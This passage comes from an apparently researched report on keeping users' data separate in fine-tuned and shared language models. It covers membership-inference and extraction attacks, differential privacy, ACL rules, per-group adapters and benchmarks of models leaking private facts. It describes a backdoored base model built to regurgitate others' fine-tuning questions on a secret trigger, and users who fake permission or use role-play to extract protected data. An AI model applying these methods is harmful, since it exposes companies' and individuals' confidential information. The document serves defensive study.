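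Ilić and colleagues compared the two methods on the same models and dataset (XSum). For GPT-2, the detection rate was 82.6 percent when they trained all the weights and 1.5 percent with LoRA. For Llama 2, which is more than 50 times as large, the rates were 99.0 and 17.6 percent. LoRA gave both models considerable protection, but the larger one less. Today's commercial models are larger still, and the researchers tried only one LoRA setting, so assuming that any adapter is safe would be unwise.

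Ran and colleagues also attacked LoRA adapters for Llama 2, using full access to the weights. After three passes through the training data, their best attack had an AUC of 0.765 on news, 0.721 on chat conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions. Randomly switching off most of the adapter's units during training, a technique called dropout, reduced the AUC by up to 0.154 with little effect on the model's performance.

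Other recent findings are mixed. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that detected 19.8 percent of the training records from one collection of web text, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that LiRA's success has been overstated. LiRA lost most of its advantage when the target model's developers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting, and its positive results became much less reliable when few of the tested records were in the training set.

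### Recognizing a user without having the documents

B is unlikely to have A's confidential memos, but may well have some of A's letters. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that such material can be enough to tell whether someone's data was in the training set. Their attacker has *m* texts by a user, none of which the model trained on, and averages the likelihood ratio:

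T = (1/m) × Σ log [p_target(xᵢ) / p_reference(xᵢ)]

The attack works because a model trained on many of a person's emails gets better at predicting that person's other emails. The researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model and gave the attacker access to its token probabilities. The AUC was 0.88 for 136 Enron email senders, 0.66 for news websites and 0.56 for Reddit users. For Enron, a single email was enough for an AUC of 0.73. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, though, the attack detected only 4.4 percent of the Enron senders, so it was better at ranking people than at identifying any one of them with confidence.

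Users who supply a large share of the data, or whose writing is distinctive, are easiest to detect. In one test, giving artificial Reddit users a recurring ten-token phrase raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. An email signature could have the same effect. Limiting each user's contribution made detection much harder. For artificial users of a news collection, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 documents per user to almost 0.5 with five. A company with only a few departments can't easily do this, since it would have to discard most of its data.

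### From recognition to extraction

The best-known early extraction attack is by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and used membership tests to pick out passages it might have memorized. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that the 2020 team identified 600 training examples this way, checking the candidates by hand.

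The number of times a secret appears in the training data matters greatly for fine-tuned models. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between one and 50 times, in a training set of about 83,000 examples. They trained LoRA adapters for four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, making three passes over the data. Their attacker could see only the model's output but knew the text that came before each secret.

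When the training data contained ten copies of each secret, the attacker recovered 64 percent of the secrets from Llama 3.2 and 88 percent from Gemma 2, but almost none from Gemma 3, where recovering 62 percent took 50 copies. The researchers also varied how often the same 50 secrets appeared in Gemma 2's training data. The attacker recovered none of them with one copy, 36 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. A price that appears in ten project reports may therefore be much easier to extract than one that appears in a single memo.

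The fourth model, VaultGemma, had been pretrained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of individual records. The attacker still recovered 46 percent of the secrets that appeared 50 times. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which covers the pretraining data but not data added later.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that attackers were generally better at extracting a secret when they knew more of the text before it. Fine-tuning consistently increased the amount of personal data that attackers could extract from smaller models, but it did not do so consistently in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

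An attacker who can tell that a text was in the training set can't always extract it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in the training set, 713 were. But even the most exposed of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90 percent confidence. Noor and colleagues likewise found that membership scores poorly predicted which secrets the attacker would recover, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.69. An audit that runs only membership tests could therefore miss the secrets most in need of protection.

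In the harbour example, if B can see token probabilities, B can test the 100 plausible prices, as with a shared cache, and see which one fine-tuning has made most probable. The model doesn't have to write out the price, and a single copy of the memo in the training data might be enough to make the real price stand out.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. Chat models are trained to behave as assistants, which makes them less likely to recite memorized text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface to weaken this assistant training, then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. If a provider trained its shared model on customers' conversations, a customer allowed to fine-tune that model might be able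 to recover some of those conversations.

### A base model built to return the data

Companies often fine-tune a free base model that someone else has published. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest publisher can prepare such a model so that it later reveals the data others fine-tune it on.

Before releasing a model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user's question from its training data that begins with a given word. A company then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private questions and answers. The fine-tuned model still responds to the secret instruction, but it now repeats the company's questions. The publisher needs only ordinary access to the fine-tuned model to extract them. It tries common opening words such as "What" and "Write", collects many replies for each, and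 drops words that mostly produce refusals or inconsistent answers.

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The attacker recovered up to 76.3 percent of the company's questions word for word without knowing how they began, and up to 94.9 percent with a full list of opening words. The researchers collected 2,000 replies for each of at least 50 opening words, so a limit on queries would slow the attack.

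The company can't easily detect the problem in advance, because the altered models did as well as normal ones on standard tests and the secret instruction can be a meaningless string that nobody would think to try. Further fine-tuning made the extraction more accurate. The attack relies on a default setting in some popular training software, which trains the model to predict the users' questions as well as the answers. Training only on the answers would presumably protect the questions much better, though the model could still memorize the answers.

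### Iruda's replies came from a database

A chatbot that repeats private messages may not have memorized them in its weights. The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old woman, in December 2020. It withdrew the service the following month, after complaints about hateful remarks and after users noticed what appeared to be real people's names and addresses in the replies. The company had collected private KakaoTalk conversations through other apps, including one that analyzed couples' messages for signs of affection.

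South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated and fined Scatter Lab in April 2021. It found that the company had used messages from about 600,000 people to develop Iruda without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda selected its replies.

The exposed details therefore came from the database. The weights affected which sentence Iruda chose, but a person had written that sentence. This made Iruda more like an assistant that searches a shared index without checking permissions. Deleting a sentence from the database would have kept the address in it out of the replies, which training the weights with differential privacy would not have done. The same messages had also shaped the weights, so deleting the database would not have removed every trace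 of them.

### What differential privacy bounds

The formal definition of differential privacy compares two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. A training method *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the method adds during training. δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails, and with δ = 0 the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. If ε and δ were both 0, the result would have the same distribution with or without the record. That would be noninterference for every record, but the model could not have learned anything from the data.

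The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each record would change the weights at each training step, reduces any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds noise to the total. Limiting the changes without adding noise gives no privacy guarantee. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, limiting alone delayed extraction from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, but for Gemma 3, with 50 copies of each secret, it raised the share recovered from 62 to 83 percent.

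The number ε limits what any attacker can learn about one record, however many questions they ask the finished model. Under pure differential privacy, the advantage of a membership test cannot exceed

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

This is 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.99 for ε = 5. The bound also limits extraction. If A's price is in one record and B has 100 equally likely candidates, B's chance of naming the right one is at most e^ε × 1/100, or 2.7 percent for ε = 1. For ε = 5 the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it doesn't limit B's chance of finding the price. For an eight-digit phone number with 100 million possibilities, ε = 5 limits the chance to about one in 670,000. A large ε can therefore protect secrets that are hard to guess, but it gives no assurance for a price or a yes-or-no decision.

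### The same secret in 50 documents

The guarantee compares training sets that differ in one record, but A's price may be in 50 documents. To remove the price completely, one has to remove all 50. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so 50 of them can change it by up to

(e^ε)⁵⁰ = e^(50ε)

The bound for the secret is therefore 50ε. With the very strict setting ε = 0.1, a membership test has an advantage of at most 0.05 for one document but at most 0.99 for the whole group. The bound on B's chance of naming the right price is no longer useful, because e⁵ × 1/100 is greater than 1.

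Removing duplicates solves this only if the documents are copies. A's price might be in a memo, a spreadsheet and the minutes of a meeting, worded differently in each. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this is normal in a company, where a user may lack access to a whole group of related records. They argue that making ε small enough to protect the group would leave the model too inaccurate to use.

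The bound describes the worst case, and real attacks may achieve much less. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues' attacker recovered none of the planted secrets, even those that appeared 50 times. The theory doesn't explain this result, because the bound for a secret that appears 50 times is 50ε = 250, which permits practically any leak. The result is still good experimental evidence that noise stops simple extraction of emails and phone numbers. A stronger attack might succeed, and so might one that only has to choose among 100 prices.

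Training LLaMA with differential privacy at ε = 15 reduced the average AUC of Fu and colleagues' membership test from 0.930 to 0.774, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### The cost in accuracy

Noor and colleagues measured accuracy at sorting news into four topics and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The second task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent.

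| Model | News, ordinary training | News, ε = 5 | Inference, ordinary training | Inference, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma, 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

These losses may be larger than necessary. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same number of passes and the same batch size with and without privacy. Kandpal and colleagues note that private training needs larger batches and more passes to work well. Even when they adjusted these settings, the loss on new Enron emails was 2.67 with a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 32) and 2.43 with ordinary training. Their private training runs took 24 hours, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training.

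Differential privacy reduces accuracy most when the training set is small, because its noise has to hide each record among fewer others. Zhang and colleagues tested this defense against the tampered base model, using 5,000 private mathematics problems. It almost completely stopped the extraction, but the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0 percent to 2.2 percent with ε = 8. Even with ε = 100, accuracy was only 4.6 percent.

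### Guarantees for a user instead of a record

Kandpal and colleagues' results are a good argument for changing what the guarantee protects. When they trained on the Enron emails with a guarantee of ε = 2 for each email, the AUC of their user-level attack fell from 0.88 to 0.65. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the share of senders the attack detected rose from 4.4 to 8.8 percent. Those percentages correspond to three and six of 68 people, so the increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the guarantee protected the most exposed people.

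User-level differential privacy uses the same inequality but lets *D* and *D′* differ in all of one user's records. The training method limits each user's total influence, so the bound stays at ε whether the user contributed one document or 50. Kandpal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such methods existed for small models but did not yet scale to large ones.

The developer still has to decide who counts as a user. If ten employees of A have each written about the bid, a guarantee of ε for each employee gives only a weaker guarantee of 10ε for the price. A provider that trains one model on thousands of companies' data could treat each company as a single user, which would protect the price no matter how many employees wrote about it. The model could then learn what many companies have in common but very little that is specific to A.

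That would make sense for a shared base model, but it would defeat the purpose of an adapter that A trains on its own documents. A small ε for all of A's data would require the adapter to turn out almost the same as if A had supplied no documents. If A wants the adapter to reflect what is in its documents, it has to accept that the weights contain its secrets, and it must restrict who may query the adapter.

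## Deciding who may use a model trained on restricted documents

Before company A can restrict who queries its adapter, it has to work out who is entitled to. Bhatt and colleagues propose a simple rule: a user may query a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document used to fine-tune it. For a model *M* trained on documents d₁ to dₙ,

users(M) = ACL(d₁) ∩ ACL(d₂) ∩ … ∩ ACL(dₙ)

This applies the rule for stored summaries to model weights. Anyone on all the lists could have read the documents and, with enough computing power, trained the same model, so its answers can't reveal anything about the documents that they weren't already entitled to find out. Unlike differential privacy, the rule works the same way no matter how much the model has memorized or how many documents contain the same secret.

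Few people might qualify to use the model. If A trained one model on all its files, perhaps only the chief executive could use it. Training only on files open to all staff would let everyone use the model, but it would have learned nothing about the harbour bid. A separate model for each employee would avoid both problems, but Bhatt and colleagues consider that far too expensive.

### Matching documents with users

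Suppose A has four documents. Alice, Bob and Carol may read D1, Alice and Carol may read D2, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan may read D3, and only Carol may read D4. A graph of these permissions has the documents on the left, the people on the right, and a line from each document to everyone who may read it. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of users in which every user has a line to every document. A can train a model on the documents in any biclique and safely offer it to the users in that biclique.

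| Training documents | Permitted users | Permissions covered |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| D1, D3 | Alice, Bob, Carol | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| D1, D2, D3 | Alice, Carol | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| D1, D2, D3, D4 | Carol | 4 × 1 = 4 |

The last column counts the lines, or permissions, in each biclique. A model trained on D1 and D3 can serve three people. Adding D2 gives the model more knowledge but excludes Bob. Both options cover six permissions, so A can't use the count to choose between them and has to decide whether Bob's access matters more than the knowledge in D2.

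If an administrator has already chosen the users, software can go through the files once and keep those that all the chosen users may read. If the users haven't been chosen, Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique that covers the most permissions. A biclique is a group of users and a set of documents in which every user may read every document. Finding the largest one is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Trying every possible group of users soon becomes impractical, since even 30 people can form more than a billion groups.

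### The shortcut in Copilot Tuning

Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which lets organizations fine-tune models on their own files, uses a faster method that Bhatt and colleagues describe. The software treats the users on each distinct ACL as a candidate group. It collects every document that all members of the group may read, then adds any other users who may read all of those documents. It discards results with too few users or documents and keeps the one that covers the most permissions.

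In the example, the four ACLs produce the four rows of the table. A minimum of three users would break the tie in favor of D1 and D3. The method is practical because a company may have a million documents but only a few hundred distinct ACLs.

The method finds the best biclique if that biclique's users match one of the ACLs, which Bhatt and colleagues expect to be common in companies. It can fail otherwise. Suppose there are only two documents, one open to Alice, Bob and Carol and the other to Alice, Bob and Dan. Training on both documents for Alice and Bob is best because it covers four permissions. But no ACL consists of just Alice and Bob, so the method finds only the two single-document options, which cover three permissions each. The result is still safe, but the model is less useful than it could have been.

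Counting permissions also treats all documents as equally valuable. A thousand canteen menus open to 500 staff account for 500,000 permissions, while 300 bid documents open to ten people account for 3,000. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important documents or users more weight, but leave this to future work.

Microsoft says that in the product, the customer configures security groups for the model, and the software excludes files that those groups can't access. The software also suggests other groups that would let it include more files. Microsoft adds that only users in the right groups can build assistants with the tuned model.

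### A separate adapter for each permission group

A provider can train one adapter on A's documents and another on B's, then check who is asking and load the right one. *AdapterSwap* (2024) does this for access categories. It trains a LoRA adapter on each category's data and gives the adapter the same access restrictions as that data. When a query arrives, a statistical model selects the relevant adapters.

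Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested several designs of this kind in *Permissioned LLMs*, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They group records that require the same credentials into a "security domain" and train an adapter for each domain. The surrounding system, which users can't alter, attaches a list of the domains the user may access to every query. Adapters trained on other domains aren't used to compute the answer, so they can't leak anything into it. This guarantee depends on the login and the list being correct, but not on the model's behavior.

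The harder problem is serving someone who has access to several domains. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods:

- They activated all the permitted adapters and averaged their effects while the model computed the answer.
- They merged the adapters' weights into one adapter in advance.
- They trained a new adapter on the combined data for each combination of domains that users needed.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the model was with the permitted adapters than with adapters for other domains. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and each user had access to two domains.

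| Test material | Averaged | Merged | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| Questions on hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| News (RCV1) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

Training together was much better in most cases. With access to a single domain, the gap on SimpleQA had been about 50 points, so averaging or merging lost more than half the benefit. Averaging broke down with more than two domains, and merging became steadily worse. Training together still worked with more than four domains, but it may require an adapter for every combination of domains, and ten domains have 1,023 combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer, though detailed ACLs could produce many. In the example with D1 to D4, each document forms its own domain because it has a different ACL.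 The four people need four different combinations.

Better ways of merging might avoid this problem. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested a method that averages the directions and sizes of the adapters' changes separately. It did not consistently improve on ordinary averaging of the weights. However, the merged models answered only about 0.5 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly with Llama and 1.2 percent with Mistral. Accuracy was so low that the experiment was a weak test of whether one method preserves knowledge better than another.

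### A separation score with two readings

Both studies also checked how separate the domains were by testing whether membership inference, with one adapter active, could tell that adapter's training texts from another domain's. Jayaraman and colleagues report average AUCs between 0.93 and 1.00 for single domains, and they interpret a high score as proof of good separation. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.61 for merged adapters, and they interpret any score above 0.5 as a sign that the design does not give strong privacy.

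These readings conflict because the score measures how recognizable an adapter's training data is to someone who can query that adapter, not what a forbidden user can learn. If only authorized people can query it, a high score is harmless and confirms that the software loaded the right weights. If the software mistakenly loads the HR adapter for an engineer, the same score indicates how much is at risk. The texts also differ in subject, as in some tests on pretraining data, so part of the score may not reflect memorization.

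### Training one model to respond to a credential

A company could avoid maintaining many adapters by training a single model to give different people different answers. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a secret key as the credential that unlocks restricted knowledge in the weights. A prompt without the key should get an answer that doesn't use that knowledge.

*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) puts the credential into the wording of the question instead. The researchers randomly divided less common words into two sets, one for authorized users and one for everyone else. After a user logs in, a small language model rewrites the question, strongly favoring words from the set for that user's role. The phrasing then identifies the role without changing the meaning much. The researchers fine-tuned a larger model to answer questions phrased for authorized users and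 refuse restricted questions phrased for everyone else.

Medical and legal questions served as examples of restricted topics. The table shows results on two collections not used for training. It also includes results for a model that received only instructions and for one fine-tuned on the original wording.

| Test and model | Refused if unauthorized: instructions only | Refused: original wording | Refused: sudoLLM | Answered if authorized: sudoLLM |
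|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, GPT-4o | 69.6% | 1.0% | 100% | 94.6% |
| MedQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.2% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 100% |
| LegalBench, GPT-4o | 46.8% | 36.8% | 100% | 84.8% |
| LegalBench, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 13.6% | 98.0% | 94.8% |

GPT-4o refused every unauthorized question in these tests, but it also refused some questions from authorized users, including about 15 percent of their legal questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered more than a third of the unauthorized medical questions. The whole project required about $1,700 for the commercial models and 100 hours of graphics-processor time. Running the method also requires an extra model to rewrite every question.

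It is easier to test whether an assistant refuses a topic than whether it protects a fact. An assistant that refuses to discuss A's bid might still suggest a suspiciously good price when someone asks for help with a different tender, because the same weights produce both answers. Saha and colleagues present their method as an addition to existing security layers, not a replacement for them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models may appear to respect access boundaries but fail with real data or detailed policies.

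*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal calculations to control its answers according to the user's permission level. Sun and colleagues tested this on hospital records with four roles, each with four levels, and between 0.0 and 2.5 percent of answers leaked restricted information. At the higher rate, someone who asked 100 independent questions would have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one leak. The method needs over 98 percent fewer trainable parameters than the one they compared it with, and they argue that separate adapters scale poorly as the number of roles and levels grows.

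A credential can also select an adapter instead of influencing a single set of weights. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train one adapter on the original data and another on data with personal details removed. A small routing program reads only the first token of the prompt. If that token is a valid key, the program selects the first adapter. Otherwise, it selects the second. Later text can't change the selection, so a prompt injection can't switch to the first adapter without the key. The program chose correctly in all their tests, and with the right key the model predicted text about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning.

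This approach relies less on the model's discretion, because the redacted adapter was never trained on the details that the software removed. But that software could well miss A's bid, as could the privacy detectors for shared caches. A lookup table that links each login to an adapter could also do the routing without any training.

Switching off the part of a model that contains a secret would be simpler still. *No More, No Less* proposes models that make less of their internal computation available at lower privilege levels, so that protection doesn't depend on a learned refusal. But once knowledge is mixed into shared weights, separating it cleanly is nearly impossible without damaging the model's general abilities, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

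### When someone loses access

Suppose A has trained a model on D1 and D3, and Bob then loses access to D1. A has to stop Bob from using the model, even though he may still read D3. A only needs to remove him from the model's list of users, and Alice and Carol can continue as before. If Bob still needs help with D3, A has to give him a model trained on D3 alone.

A reliable system would keep a record of each model's training documents and recalculate who may use the model whenever one of those documents' ACLs changes. Deleted documents would need to stay in the record because the model's weights still contain traces of them. The system could not revoke access from a user who had already downloaded the adapter.

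Withdrawing a document is much harder when other people need to keep using the model. Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so D1 affects what the model later learns from D3, and A can't simply subtract D1's contribution. The sure way to remove D1 is to delete the adapter and train a new one from the base model without it. Researchers are also developing "unlearning" methods that try to remove selected knowledge without full retraining. These may take less computation, but failing to extract D1 afterwards would not prove that it was gone.

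Dividing the data among more adapters reduces the retraining needed to remove a document, so *AdapterSwap* can split an access category into smaller parts. If A has 10,000 documents in 20 equal parts, removing one document means retraining on 499 documents instead of 9,999. However, the software then has to combine more adapters to answer a question, and Jayaraman and colleagues' models lost accuracy when they did this. If A has instead trained an adapter for every combination of ten domains, removing a document would mean replacing 512 of the 1,023 adapters, because that many include the document's domain.

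Replacing a stolen key is easier than removing a document. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's design, a stolen key works until the company revokes it, but the company can issue a new key and retrain only the small routing program.

Copilot Tuning trains on a snapshot of a company's files. According to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice to administrators, the snapshot doesn't update automatically, so customers have to retrain their assistants if the content changes. During the public preview, Microsoft may keep the tuning data for up to two years unless someone deletes it earlier. Administrators can quickly remove a model from production so that nobody uses it while the company trains a replacement.

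### Leaks the rule cannot prevent

Bhatt and colleagues describe their rule as provably preventing leaks from fine-tuned models. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the ACLs are correct. The salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, for example, would qualify as training material for a model that all staff may use. Correcting the ACL would protect the spreadsheet in a document index once the index was updated, but a model already trained on the spreadsheet could keep exposing the salaries until A withdrew the model. Bhatt and colleagues leave detecting faulty ACLs to future work.

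The rule also assumes that the base model contains no secrets. Bhatt and colleagues start from a publicly available model. If a provider had trained the base model on its customers' conversations, checking the ACLs of A's documents would not protect B's secrets.

The rule also does not control what authorized users do with the answers. Carol may use a model trained on all four documents, and she can copy its description of D4 into an email to Bob. If she asks an assistant to write the email, the all-participants rule would require the assistant to use a model that Bob may also query, but neither rule stops her from pasting in an answer she received earlier.

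Such an answer can return as training data. Suppose Carol asks the model for a report that draws on D4 and saves it in a folder that Alice, Bob and Dan can open. Like other copies, the report doesn't inherit D4's ACL. The next time A trains a model for all four people, the software can include the report without breaking the rule, and Bob can then learn from the model things in D4 that he was never allowed to read. To prevent this, the software would have to record which model wrote the report and restrict it to people who may use that model.

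## How well models keep one user's information from another

A company can control who reads a document or queries a model, but an assistant often has to read information that it mustn't pass on. To answer a supplier's question about delivery dates, company A's assistant may need to read an email thread that also mentions the $41.7 million bid. Once the thread is in the context, keeping the bid out of the reply depends entirely on the model.

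Sometimes the model has an explicit rule to follow, such as a list of people who may see salary data. Often it has no such rule and must judge what the people involved would consider proper. Researchers have tested models in both situations.

### When a disclosure is proper

Tests without an explicit rule usually rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, a disclosure violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting where people shared the information. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that matter: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is passed on.

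A's HR director can properly send the engineer's salary to the firm that runs A's payroll, on the understanding that the firm will use it only to pay the engineer. Sending the same figure to a coworker is improper, even though only the recipient has changed. Sending it to a bank is normally improper too, unless the engineer has applied for a mortgage and agreed to the check. Even then, the bank has no claim to the engineer's medical records.

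An access control list (ACL) can't express most of these distinctions, but it gives a definite answer, which contextual integrity sometimes doesn't. Fu and colleagues point out that privacy norms vary between organizations and cultures, and that people may disagree about what is appropriate.

### Personal facts in the wrong message

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2024), by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, introduced ConfAIde, an early test of language models based on this theory. It included cases in which a model receives information from several sources and writes something for other people to read. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39 percent of the time. That model is long out of date, and ConfAIde's scenarios were simple, often with a single secret to protect.

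*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants with much fuller memories. The researchers invented ten people and gave the assistant roughly 147 facts about each, on matters such as health, money and legal disputes. The assistant then wrote messages for about 46 purposes per person, such as applying for a bank loan. On average, a message needed seven of the facts, and another 84 were inappropriate to include. GPT-5 sorted the facts by answering as three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed.

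Each model wrote every message five times. The table shows the share of facts that each model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, and the share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
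| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These rates are high partly because they add up leaks over many messages. GPT-5 had leaked only 0.1 percent of the facts after one task, but 9.6 percent after 40 tasks and 25.1 percent when it repeated each task five times. If a fact has a probability *p* of leaking each time, the chance that it leaks at least once in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The average fact was inappropriate to share for about 26 of a person's purposes, so it had about 130 chances to leak. A 0.22 percent probability of leaking each time would be enough to produce GPT-5's result. Real leaks are less evenly spread, but the calculation shows why a model can do well on a one-message test and still reveal a quarter of someone's private facts over months of use.

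The models often chose the right subject but failed to separate necessary details from unnecessary ones. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7 percent of the necessary financial facts and 14.3 percent of the inappropriate ones. Other disclosures had little to do with the task. One message about lease terms told the landlord that the tenant's nursing license had been suspended.

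When GPT-5 was told to put privacy first, it leaked less but also left out more of what the messages needed. Qwen3 30B leaked less when it reasoned before answering, with almost no loss of necessary facts.

The true leak rates may be higher, because the model that checked the messages counted a fact as revealed only if its whole value appeared explicitly, not if a message hinted at it or paraphrased it vaguely. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also criticizes the dataset because many of its memories make sense only alongside others, and because a large part of the published version lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

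### Assistants that write to colleagues

Fu and colleagues built a similar test for the workplace. In one of its 125 scenarios, a data scientist asks an assistant to email the department head and request money for more graphics processors. The assistant searches the data scientist's emails, chats and calendar. It finds usage statistics that support the request, but also complaints about how the department shares its processors and a remark about playing video games during an outage.

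Each scenario normally had four items of information that the model's message needed to include and four that it should leave out. Grok-3 included at least one sensitive item in 50.9 percent of cases, GPT-5 in 27.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 15.8 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 conveyed only 53 percent of the necessary items, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5 and 95 percent for Grok-3. Models leaked more when writing to a superior than to a subordinate. They were generally more careful with people outside the company, but still made serious mistakes, such as revealing the price at which their own side would walk away from a negotiation.

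Users can cause leaks without meaning to. When they told GPT-5 that the task was important and asked it to be thorough, it disclosed more sensitive items and conveyed slightly less of the necessary information. Listing useful sources without first checking them for private material nearly doubled the share of messages with a leak.

Privacy instructions helped a little. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced GPT-5's leak rate from 27.8 to 21.3 percent, but also reduced the share of necessary items it conveyed from 93 to 81 percent. An instruction to consider the roles of the sender and recipient reduced the leak rate to 22.1 percent and the share of necessary items conveyed to 85 percent.

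Within the GPT-4.1 family, larger models conveyed more of the necessary information but also leaked more. But in CIMemories, larger Qwen3 models leaked less, up to a point. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often miss sensitive details in long documents and so can't repeat them. CIMemories presented its facts as short statements, which even a small model could easily find.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* also reports that risks were substantially higher when researchers turned fixed privacy tests into live tasks for agents. A good score on written questions about privacy may therefore be a poor predictor of what an assistant will put in an email.

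### Training for better judgment

Developers can train a model to make these decisions instead of relying on instructions. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. With only about 700 synthetic examples, they substantially reduced improper disclosures in models of several sizes without hurting the models' task performance. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test of assistants that use tools.

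Lan and colleagues' training method carried over less well to a large memory. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters leaked about 26 percent of the facts in CIMemories after 48 tasks, and about 21 percent after training with their method. A new method, SELFCI, kept the figure below 5 percent through self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. The result may not hold for the much larger models in commercial assistants.

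Later training can also undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) shows that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can weaken its ability to tell necessary facts from inappropriate ones. For example, the model might then mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This can happen even when the training data looks harmless, so a company that fine-tunes a model that protects private information needs to retest whether it still does.

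Some mistakes come from missing information rather than poor judgment. If an engineer asks for a project's wage costs, the model can't know whether the engineer has just taken over the budget unless the context includes that information. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* identifies such ambiguity as a crucial barrier to good decisions. In its experiments, using the model's explanations to find what was unclear and then supplying the missing details improved precision by up to 13.3 percent.

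### An explicit list of who may know

Muses-Bench, the test in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, removes most of this ambiguity. Yang and colleagues gave each of 26 models a protected resource, such as a salary database, and the names of the people allowed to see it. They told each model to give those people the full content and refuse everyone else, so this part of the test didn't require working out any social norms.

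Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in 216 scenarios, with up to ten rounds of conversation. In some runs, unauthorized users simply asked for the information. In others, they falsely claimed to have permission, said the matter was urgent, or used role-play to get around the rule. Yang and colleagues calculated two scores:

privacy = 100 × (1 − unauthorized users who gained access / all unauthorized users)

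utility = 100 × authorized users who received the content / all authorized users

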